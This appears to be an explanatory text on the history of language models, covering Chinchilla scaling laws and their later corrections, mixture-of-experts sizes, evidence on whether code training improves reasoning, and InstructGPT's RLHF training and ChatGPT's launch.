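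Compute is about $6ND$, so more of one means less of the other. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives

$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \qquad D_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, the two exponents are equal, and parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. With an exponent of 0.50, a tenfold increase in compute should be used to train a model with 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the tokens, whereas Kaplan had advised 5.4 times the parameters. Repeating the second method gave 0.50 on a different collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code.

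Estimates from the three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind then trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280B | 70B |
| Training tokens | 300B | 1.4T |
| Compute, by the $6ND$ rule | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Penalty for finite size, $A/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.052 | 0.083 |
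| Penalty for finite data, $B/D^{\beta}$ | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

DeepMind's more detailed counts for Gopher are $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ and $6.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the budgets were closer than the rule suggests. Gopher's limited data added almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Cutting the parameters to a quarter raised the loss by 0.03, but the additional text lowered it by 0.09.

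The formula also predicts that the largest models gained little from their extra compute. It predicts a loss of 1.99 for Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 70% more compute than Gopher but has the same predicted loss. It predicts 1.92 for PaLM, which used more than four times Chinchilla's compute. These figures are a rough guide, since the constants come from DeepMind's own text and tokenization.

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. Scores on five common-sense tests again improved less, by zero to five points. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on all but one of the common-sense tests where both had results, with less than a seventh of the parameters.

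Some of this improvement had causes other than the new balance of size and data. Chinchilla used a better optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes) and stored its parameters more precisely, and both changes helped in a test on a smaller model. Chinchilla had also seen more text, so more test questions may have leaked into its training. DeepMind had only two large runs to compare, but a small experiment avoided most of these problems. Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with $10^{21}$ FLOP each, one with the 4.7 billion parameters that Kaplan's laws recommended and one with the 2.8 billion that their own analysis recommended. The smaller model reached a lower loss.

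*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper, estimates that a model of GPT-3's size should train on about 4 trillion tokens, more than ten times what GPT-3 received. A trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion tokens and over 200 times Gopher's compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency by 2023 to the change from Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's.

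### Why Kaplan's estimate was off

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it until the end of the run. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model, so the learning rate was still high when they measured the loss early in a run. This made short training look worse than it is.

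This explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it step by step, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size fell like this:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the final layer | 0.71 |
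| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate by the end of each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without lowering the learning rate | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's team had originally measured 0.88, and arrived at 0.73 after an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text processed in each training step.)

The final layer turns a token's vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for large models but by about 90% for the smallest, which tilts the fitted line. The warm-up tilted the line further because it lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. These models needed extra data to get past it, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly with scale.

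In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) took Chinchilla's loss formula, left out the parameters that encode tokens and positions, as Kaplan had, and considered only models in Kaplan's size range. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They attribute most of the discrepancy between Kaplan and Chinchilla to the omitted parameters, but in Porian's experiments the omission explains less than half of it. Part of that disagreement arises because Pearce and Song were explaining Kaplan's adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian was explaining the original 0.88. Both papers found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little and that including very small models had skewed Kaplan's results.

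Chinchilla's own formula contained errors too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, had about 20. The authors work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in a chart and fitted the formula again:

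$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. The published paper had also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28. The early stop explains why the paper gave such a narrow range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken some 600,000 training runs to establish. With the new constants, the exponent is 0.51 and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which strengthens DeepMind's main conclusion. However, the new formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, about half the original gap.

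The best ratio of tokens to parameters can differ from 20. Besiroglu and colleagues point to work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers found that better data lowers it.

### Total and active parameters

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many such networks, called experts, and a small router. The router computes a score for each expert from the token's vector and sends the token to the one or few experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores, and doesn't run the other experts for that token. The router and experts are trained together, usually with an extra penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts.

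A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of parameters active for each token. All the parameters must fit in memory, but only the active ones count towards the compute per token, so $N$ in the training-compute estimate $6ND$ is the active count. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, has 46.7 billion parameters and uses 12.9 billion of them for each token.

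Google researchers had already built mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters in 2021. The creators of Megatron-Turing NLG therefore claimed only the largest "monolithic" model. Smith and colleagues thought it unclear whether a mixture of experts could get as much out of each parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues cited evidence that the advantage shrinks in very large models, though they suspected that this evidence understated it. By 2026 the largest open-weight models were all mixtures of experts:

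| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense, not open-weight) | May 2020 | 175B | 175B |
| Llama 3.1 (dense) | Jul 2024 | 405B | 405B |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 671B | 37B |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744B | 40B |
| Qwen3.8 | Jul 2026 | 2,400B | 95B |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2,800B | 104B |

Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3, but uses fewer of them for each token.

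### Smaller models, trained for longer

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Chinchilla's ratio minimises only the loss for a given training budget. A company also has to pay to run the model. Processing or generating one token takes about $2N$ operations, a third of what training on it takes. A model the size of Chinchilla has therefore used as much compute serving users as it did in training once it has handled 4.2 trillion tokens for them.

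Training a smaller model for longer can save compute overall. By the corrected loss formula, a model with 35 billion parameters needs about 3.6 trillion tokens to reach the loss predicted for Chinchilla. Training it takes 30% more compute, but serving each token takes half as much, so it uses less compute in total after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. Meta went much further in 2024, when it trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. It had trained a Llama 2 model of the same size on 2 trillion tokens in 2023.

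Small models improved quickly as a result. Chinchilla scored above 60% on MMLU in 2022 with 70 billion parameters, and Scientific American reports that a model with 3.8 billion did so by 2024. The magazine overlooks Chinchilla and gives 540 billion as the smallest size that could reach that score in 2022. Parameter counts from different years are therefore a poor guide to which model is better.

### Undisclosed sizes

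GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters to the earlier pursuit of faster processor clock speeds, which had reached a dead end. The often-cited figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is a rumour that OpenAI has never confirmed.

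Outsiders have since had to infer sizes from how fast and how cheaply companies serve their models. Erdil (2024) used this method in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an Epoch AI newsletter issue from December. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. The original GPT-4 cost $60 per million, and its faster successor, GPT-4 Turbo, reached at most 55 tokens per second. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and concluded that frontier models had become roughly ten times smaller since GPT-4.

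The sizes in this estimate are much less certain than the trend towards smaller models. Erdil said his figure for GPT-4o could be off by a factor of two. Prices include an unknown profit margin, and the speed of a mixture-of-experts model depends heavily on its active parameters, so its total parameter count is hard to infer. The tenfold reduction also relies on the rumoured size of GPT-4. But open-weight models, whose sizes are public, support the trend. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both scored above the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

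Erdil thought demand for cheap service after ChatGPT had pushed companies towards smaller models, which they also improved by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. He thought the move to Chinchilla's ratio and the growing use of long chains of thought had also favoured smaller models. A model that writes ten hidden tokens for each visible one has to write them cheaply. He expected models to stop shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

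Nobody outside the laboratories can check that forecast. OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as its largest chat model yet, but didn't give its size. It did publish the size of GPT-OSS, its open-weight model of August 2025, whose larger version has 117 billion parameters. No official counts exist for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026. *Frontier AI model growth slows as small models scale up* (BizTechReports, 2026) quotes an estimate by the consultancy Omdia that frontier parameter counts have grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold in the two years before. For closed models, that rate is a guess, because so many sizes are secret. Among open-weight models, total parameter counts have recently grown much faster, from DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion in nineteen months.

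## Did training on code make language models better at reasoning?

Training on code made language models much better at writing programs, but the evidence that it also improved their general reasoning is weaker. Experiments that varied the amount of code found gains in arithmetic and in tasks with a formal output, small or mixed effects on reasoning in ordinary language, and losses on some tests of language and knowledge. The claim that code improves reasoning came from models that OpenAI developed from its work on code in 2021 and 2022.

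### Codex

GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, although OpenAI had not specifically trained it to. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a set of GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained further on 100 billion tokens of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers as they type.

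Researchers had mostly graded generated programs by their overlap with a reference solution, as they did with translations. Overlap is a poor measure for code, because programs that look different can do the same thing, and changing one character can change what a program does. Chen and colleagues instead wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each give a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do. The problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which run the function on particular inputs and check the outputs. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises.

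Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, they generated $n = 200$ programs per problem, counted the number $c$ that passed, and calculated

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs picked at random from the 200 are all wrong, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all problems. If 10 of the 200 programs pass, the problem scores 0.05 on pass@1 and about 0.41 on pass@10.

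The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and about 70% with a hundred. GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4% with one attempt. Its training data was 8% GitHub code, so even a modest share of code greatly improved programming ability.

Codex was still poor at following instructions with several steps. Chen and colleagues wrote descriptions that chained simple operations, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. They noted that a human programmer who can chain two operations can chain any number.

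Chen and colleagues found that training Codex on ordinary text first did not help as much as they had expected either. Codex models that started from GPT-3's parameters learned faster than models that started from random ones, but ended up no better. They thought the code dataset might be so large that the earlier training no longer mattered.

### AlphaCode

HumanEval problems mostly tell the programmer what to do. Programming contests are harder, because entrants have to devise an algorithm from a description of a puzzle. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe a DeepMind system for such problems. They pretrained transformers with up to 41 billion parameters on 715 gigabytes of GitHub code, and fine-tuned them on human solutions to about 13,000 contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode then went through four steps:

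1. It generated up to millions of programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the prompts included randomly chosen difficulty ratings and topic labels.
2. It ran each program on the example inputs in the problem description and discarded those with wrong outputs. This removed about 99% of them. For roughly one problem in ten, no program passed.
3. It ran the remaining programs on new inputs, which a second model had written, and grouped together programs that gave the same outputs.
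4. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten. Correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones can be wrong in many ways, so large groups are more likely to be correct.

Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten recent contests on Codeforces, a popular competition site, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median entrant. They took care to rule out memorization, and all the training data predated the test problems. But much of this result came from searching through an enormous number of attempts, which no human entrant could do.

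### The origin of the claim about reasoning

In 2022 OpenAI's best general-purpose models also descended from a code model. OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series on a blend of text and code, according to its index of models for researchers, which survives in a copy at scuttle.klotz.me. The base model was code-davinci-002, a successor to Codex that scored 47.0% on HumanEval with one attempt, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023). OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions, which produced text-davinci-002, and developed later models in the series from that.

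These models reasoned better than the original GPT-3. According to *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024), Fu, Peng and Khot speculated in a December 2022 blog post that code was at least partly responsible for the improvement from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002. They thought it had helped especially with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

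The idea is plausible, since a program sets out a procedure step by step, and a value defined on one line may matter a hundred lines later. But OpenAI had changed several things at once. The newer model had also learned from more recent text, and OpenAI did not publish how much data or compute it used to train the model. Outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison, because OpenAI withdrew both models on 4 January 2024, the date given in its *GPT-4 API general availability*.

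Madaan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners*, had already compared code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 on tasks unrelated to programming. In one, the model received the steps of an everyday activity, such as serving pies, and had to work out which steps must come before which. In another, it had to produce a graph of how an argument supports or counters a belief. The researchers wrote the few-shot examples either as plain text or as Python code that defined the same graph.

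| Model | Prompt | Order of steps (F1) | Argument graphs with a valid structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Text | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| text-davinci-002 | Python | 49.3 | 33.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | Text | 44.5 | 38.0 |
| code-davinci-002 | Python | 56.5 | 45.2 |

On both tasks, combining the code model with a Python prompt improved results by more than the sum of their separate effects. Madaan and colleagues concluded that models of code are better at this kind of reasoning than models of natural language. But according to OpenAI's index, text-davinci-002 was a further-trained version of code-davinci-002, so both models had learned from the same code, which undermines that conclusion. The experiment shows that prompts written as code can help and that instruction tuning may have weakened this skill, but it does not show what code training contributed.

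### Experiments that varied the training data

A better test trains similar models with and without code. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 100 gigabytes of mostly Chinese text and 50 gigabytes of Python. They compared it with two existing models that had trained only on text:

| Test | Text only, 2.6B | Text only, 13B | Text and code, 2.6B |
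|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (%) | 36.4 | 45.5 | 40.9 |
| Legal questions (%) | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.7 |
| Science questions (%) | 45.9 | 45.2 | 46.1 |
| Analogies (%) | 32.2 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Questions about code (%) | 47.0 | 46.9 | 50.5 |

The model with code outperformed the text-only model of the same size on every test, and the much larger text-only model on every test except logic. But most of the differences outside programming are small. All the logic scores are multiples of 1/22, so that test probably had only 22 questions, which would mean the model with code got just one more right than the text-only model of the same size. The comparison was also unequal because, as Petty and colleagues point out, the model with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only models on about 26.5 billion, with slightly different network designs and optimizer settings.

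Ma and colleagues also tried adding code only during instruction tuning. This raised the 2.6-billion-parameter text model's scores on logic and law but lowered its scores on science and analogies. If code helps general reasoning, it seems to do so mainly in pretraining.

The largest set of experiments is in *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers at the company Cohere pretrained 64 models. They kept the text-only data free of code and compared several ways of adding it. One model with 470 million parameters trained on 200 billion tokens of code and then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It scored 8.8% higher on a set of 11 language-reasoning tests than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text. A model that trained on equal parts of code and text throughout gained only 3.2%. These percentages are relative, so an 8.8% gain would raise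 a score from 50 to 54.4.

Too much code lowered scores on knowledge tests. The best model, which trained on an equal mixture of code and text and then on mostly text, scored 4.1% higher on factual questions than the text-only model and 22.2% higher than the model that kept the equal mixture throughout. This implies that the equal-mixture model scored about 15% lower than the text-only model. Code quality also mattered. Replacing code from the web with formally verified synthetic Python programs raised reasoning scores by 9%.

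Petty and colleagues found a sharper division between tasks. They trained models with 374 million parameters, using five random starting points for each mixture of text and code. In one design, code replaced text, keeping the total at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added as many as 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained text-only models on these larger totals, to separate the effect of code from the effect of more data.

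Code helped models translate sentences into formal notation, for example turning "a hedgehog ate the cake" into an expression that labels the hedgehog as the agent. The tests used combinations that were missing from the models' fine-tuning data. When code replaced text, the fitted trend on the harder combinations in the simpler of two notations rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code. Models trained on more code were better at assigning each word its proper role but hardly any better at balancing brackets, so practice with brackets doesn't explain the improvement. Arithmetic also improved, especially with long numbers, although the gains peaked at 40 to 50% code when code replaced text.

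On other tasks, more code lowered performance. The models became worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones, recognizing what a speaker implies, finding the shared meaning of word parts, answering general-knowledge questions and reasoning about fantasy stories. These losses occurred even when the amount of text stayed the same, so less training text can't fully explain them. Across all the multiple-choice tasks in the replacement design, code significantly increased the spread of effects and the size of the best gains, but the average effect was not statistically significant.

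*The Magic Correlations* (2026) found a similar split when comparing pretraining mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday physical situations (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77), and on QNLI and MNLI, two tests of language understanding. Correlations were positive but weaker for tests of social situations (0.51), yes-or-no questions (0.35) and general common sense (0.24). Correlations based on only three proportions of code are unreliable, and because every mixture contained code, the comparison can't show whether some code is better than none.

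These results are fairly consistent. Code most reliably improves tasks that resemble it, and too much of it weakens a model's knowledge and some of its language skills. Aryabumi's best models may have gained on both reasoning and knowledge because they finished training on mostly text, whereas Petty's models trained on code and text mixed throughout. Skill with structured output became more valuable once models had to call tools, because a tool call is usually a short piece of structured data. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) suggests that small models trained mostly on code produce such calls more readily because braces, quotation marks and colons are common in code and rare in prose.

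None of this establishes what code did for GPT-3.5. The models trained on code in these comparisons had at most 2.8 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion. Models that small are poor at chain-of-thought reasoning, the ability that Fu and colleagues most wanted to explain. Aryabumi and colleagues told readers to expect similar results in larger models, but VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* reports that cost kept them from testing this. Developers have nevertheless included code in pretraining, and it made up 4.5% of the data for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3.

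### Automatic checks

Code also helps training in a way that doesn't depend on transfer to other tasks, because a computer can check a program by running tests, without a person reading it. Chen and colleagues already used such tests to prepare training data. They gathered 10,000 problems from contest and interview-practice sites, and about 40,000 more by recording the inputs and outputs of functions while open-source projects ran their own tests. Codex attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers dropped the problems it never solved, judging them too ambiguous or difficult. Further training on correct solutions to the rest raised the largest model's HumanEval score from 28.8% to 37.7%.

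Tests were even more useful for choosing among answers. When the improved model wrote 100 programs per problem, picking the one it gave the highest average probability per token solved 44.5% of the problems. Picking one that passed the tests solved 77.5%, so the model could often write a correct program but not identify it.

In these experiments, Codex still learned by imitating existing solutions. Developers of reasoning models later used test results as rewards in reinforcement learning, and SWE-bench used projects' own tests to evaluate coding agents. Both uses require thorough tests. Li and colleagues inspected programs that had passed all the tests for 50 HumanEval problems and judged 30% of the programs wrong. In their own contest data, generating more tests and removing problems with too few reduced the rate from 62% to 4%.

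## Why did ChatGPT succeed where earlier dialogue models had not?

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a general-purpose assistant that anyone could use for free on a web page. Most earlier dialogue models could chat but were little help with practical tasks, and developers often kept the more capable ones from the public. Little of the technology in ChatGPT was new. Its base model had finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI had published the method for turning such a model into an assistant that March. ChatGPT's popularity surprised its developers, who could not fully explain it.

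### Earlier dialogue models

Google announced Meena, a chatbot meant to talk about any subject, in January 2020. Adiwardana and Luong (2020), in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, suggested uses such as practising a foreign language. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and learned only by predicting the next token in 40 billion words of social-media conversations.

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, evaluated Meena by asking crowdworkers whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. They added the second question because a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86%, and Mitsuku, an older prize-winning chatbot, scored 56%. Versions of Meena with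 lower perplexity had better conversations, so the researchers thought that better next-token prediction might be enough to reach the human score, though neither question measured whether a reply was useful.

Google's next dialogue model, LaMDA, was far larger, with up to 137 billion parameters, and was trained on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes training it further on crowdworkers' ratings of thousands of conversations so that it could rate its own replies. It generated several candidates, discarded those with a low safety rating, and chose the best of the rest, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness. LaMDA could also check a draft with a search system, a calculator and a translator and then correct it, for example changing Rafael Nadal's age from 31 to 35 after a search.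 Scale alone did little for safety, since a model that imitates web text also imitates its unsafe parts, but the further training improved every measure.

The other well-known systems of 2022 used a range of methods:

| System | Developer | Method | Fate before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (2020) | Google | Prediction of social-media conversations | No public demo |
| LaMDA (2021–22) | Google | Self-rated replies, with search | No general release |
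| BlenderBot 3 (August 2022) | Meta | Fine-tuning on conversations, with search | Public demo, little success |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Anthropic | Human feedback | Kept for research |
| Sparrow (September 2022) | DeepMind | Human feedback, with search | No public release |
| Galactica (November 2022) | Meta | Pretraining on scientific text | Withdrawn after three days |

Sparrow's training was the most similar to ChatGPT's. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* notes that Sparrow could also look up current information, which ChatGPT could not do at first. Meta's BlenderBot and Galactica did reach the public, but Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that BlenderBot flopped. Galactica, which was meant to help scientists, was online for only three days.

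Google said in 2020 that it would not offer a public demo of Meena until it had vetted the model for safety, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world*. LaMDA's replies were still less safe than those of crowdworkers, and known sources supported only 73.2% of its replies that contained factual claims. False answers were also a particular risk for a search company. Sandhini Agarwal, one of ChatGPT's makers, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that a single factual error had become a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect accuracy from search engines.

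Anthropic was more concerned about the effect on other developers. It trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in the spring of 2022, and explained a year later that it had used the model for safety research first. It was wary of speeding up AI progress by showing what the newest models could do.

### Instruction tuning

A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request isn't always an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and responded with three more story assignments. More assignments are a reasonable continuation of a web page that begins with a writing exercise, but they are useless to someone who wants a story.

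Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of instructions and good responses. Two 2021 projects, FLAN and T0, made such examples from existing language-processing datasets. For instance, a film review labelled "favourable" can be turned into an example by adding a question about whether the critic liked the film, with "yes" as the correct response. Researchers trained a model on examples from many tasks and tested it on tasks they had left out. Several studies found that this training improved performance on the new tasks, both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

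Datasets such as FLAN and T0 mostly covered tasks that a computer can score automatically, like classification and question answering. Those two tasks made up only about 18% of the OpenAI customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues examined, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Both models beat plain GPT-3 but did only as well as GPT-3 given a well-chosen prompt. OpenAI therefore collected its own examples and added a second kind of training.

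### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT is a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that a second model, trained on human preferences, scores highly. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments, and the training had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to 12,725 prompts. They had written most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from customers who used OpenAI's API. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which produced what is called the supervised model.
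2. For each of 33,207 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward.
3. The supervised model wrote responses to 31,144 customer prompts, and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then adjusted the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. This step needed no new human labels.

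A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$, the reward model $r_\theta$ learns by minimising

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first response. If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, the probability assigned to that preference is 0.88 and the pair's loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so a single reward has no meaning on its own.

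In the third step, the language model $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ starts as a copy of the supervised model $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The first term is the reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. A response that has become ten times as probable as under the supervised model loses $\beta \log 10 \approx 2.3\beta$ of its reward. The reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, so without the penalty, training could find odd responses that it scores too highly. The last term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well. OpenAI added it because reinforcement learning had lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation. It reduced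 these declines but did not remove all of them.

### What the 1.3-billion-parameter result shows

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs 85% of the time when comparing them with GPT-3's, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred outputs from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

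This comparison shows that GPT-3 often failed to give people what they had asked for, and that training could fix much of this without a larger model. It doesn't show that the small model knew more or reasoned better. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model was slightly less truthful than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models improved on GPT-3.

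InstructGPT did about as well on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 as on prompts from customers using an earlier version of InstructGPT, which could have favoured it. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Still, the judges had to guess what each customer wanted, and they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

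InstructGPT also beat the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time, so the rankings and reinforcement learning improved considerably on demonstrations alone. The two training stages took about 65 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the compute for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that for their customers' tasks, this kind of training was a better investment than a larger model.

InstructGPT still had faults that would matter in a public chatbot. It could accept a false premise, as when it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating and offered several theories. OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness in training, so the model usually followed even harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3.

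### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same three steps, starting from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, which descended from code-davinci-002. The main change was in the data. According to OpenAI's launch announcement (2022), trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from their own conversations with the chatbot.

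The announcement compares InstructGPT and ChatGPT on a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT described how excited he was to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506 and then imagined what might have surprised him. OpenAI chose this example, and also listed ChatGPT's faults, including false but plausible answers, long-winded replies and a tendency to guess what an ambiguous question meant.

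OpenAI called the release a "research preview" and hoped to learn about these faults from users. According to Khaleej Times, some employees had worried that a chatbot based on a two-year-old model might seem boring. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that he had thought it was unlikely to succeed because there had been so many earlier attempts at a general-purpose chatbot, although a private trial had been encouraging. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had expected it to gain a following, but not mainstream popularity.

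Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how many people used ChatGPT in its first months. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users by January 2023. Two people with knowledge of the figures told the reporter of a Khaleej Times article that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months and about 5 million visits a day. Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023) put the number of users at 5 million or more. Some of the disagreement may come from different dates and definitions of a user. Even 30 million in two months would be remarkable, since Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users in early November 2025.

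### Competing explanations

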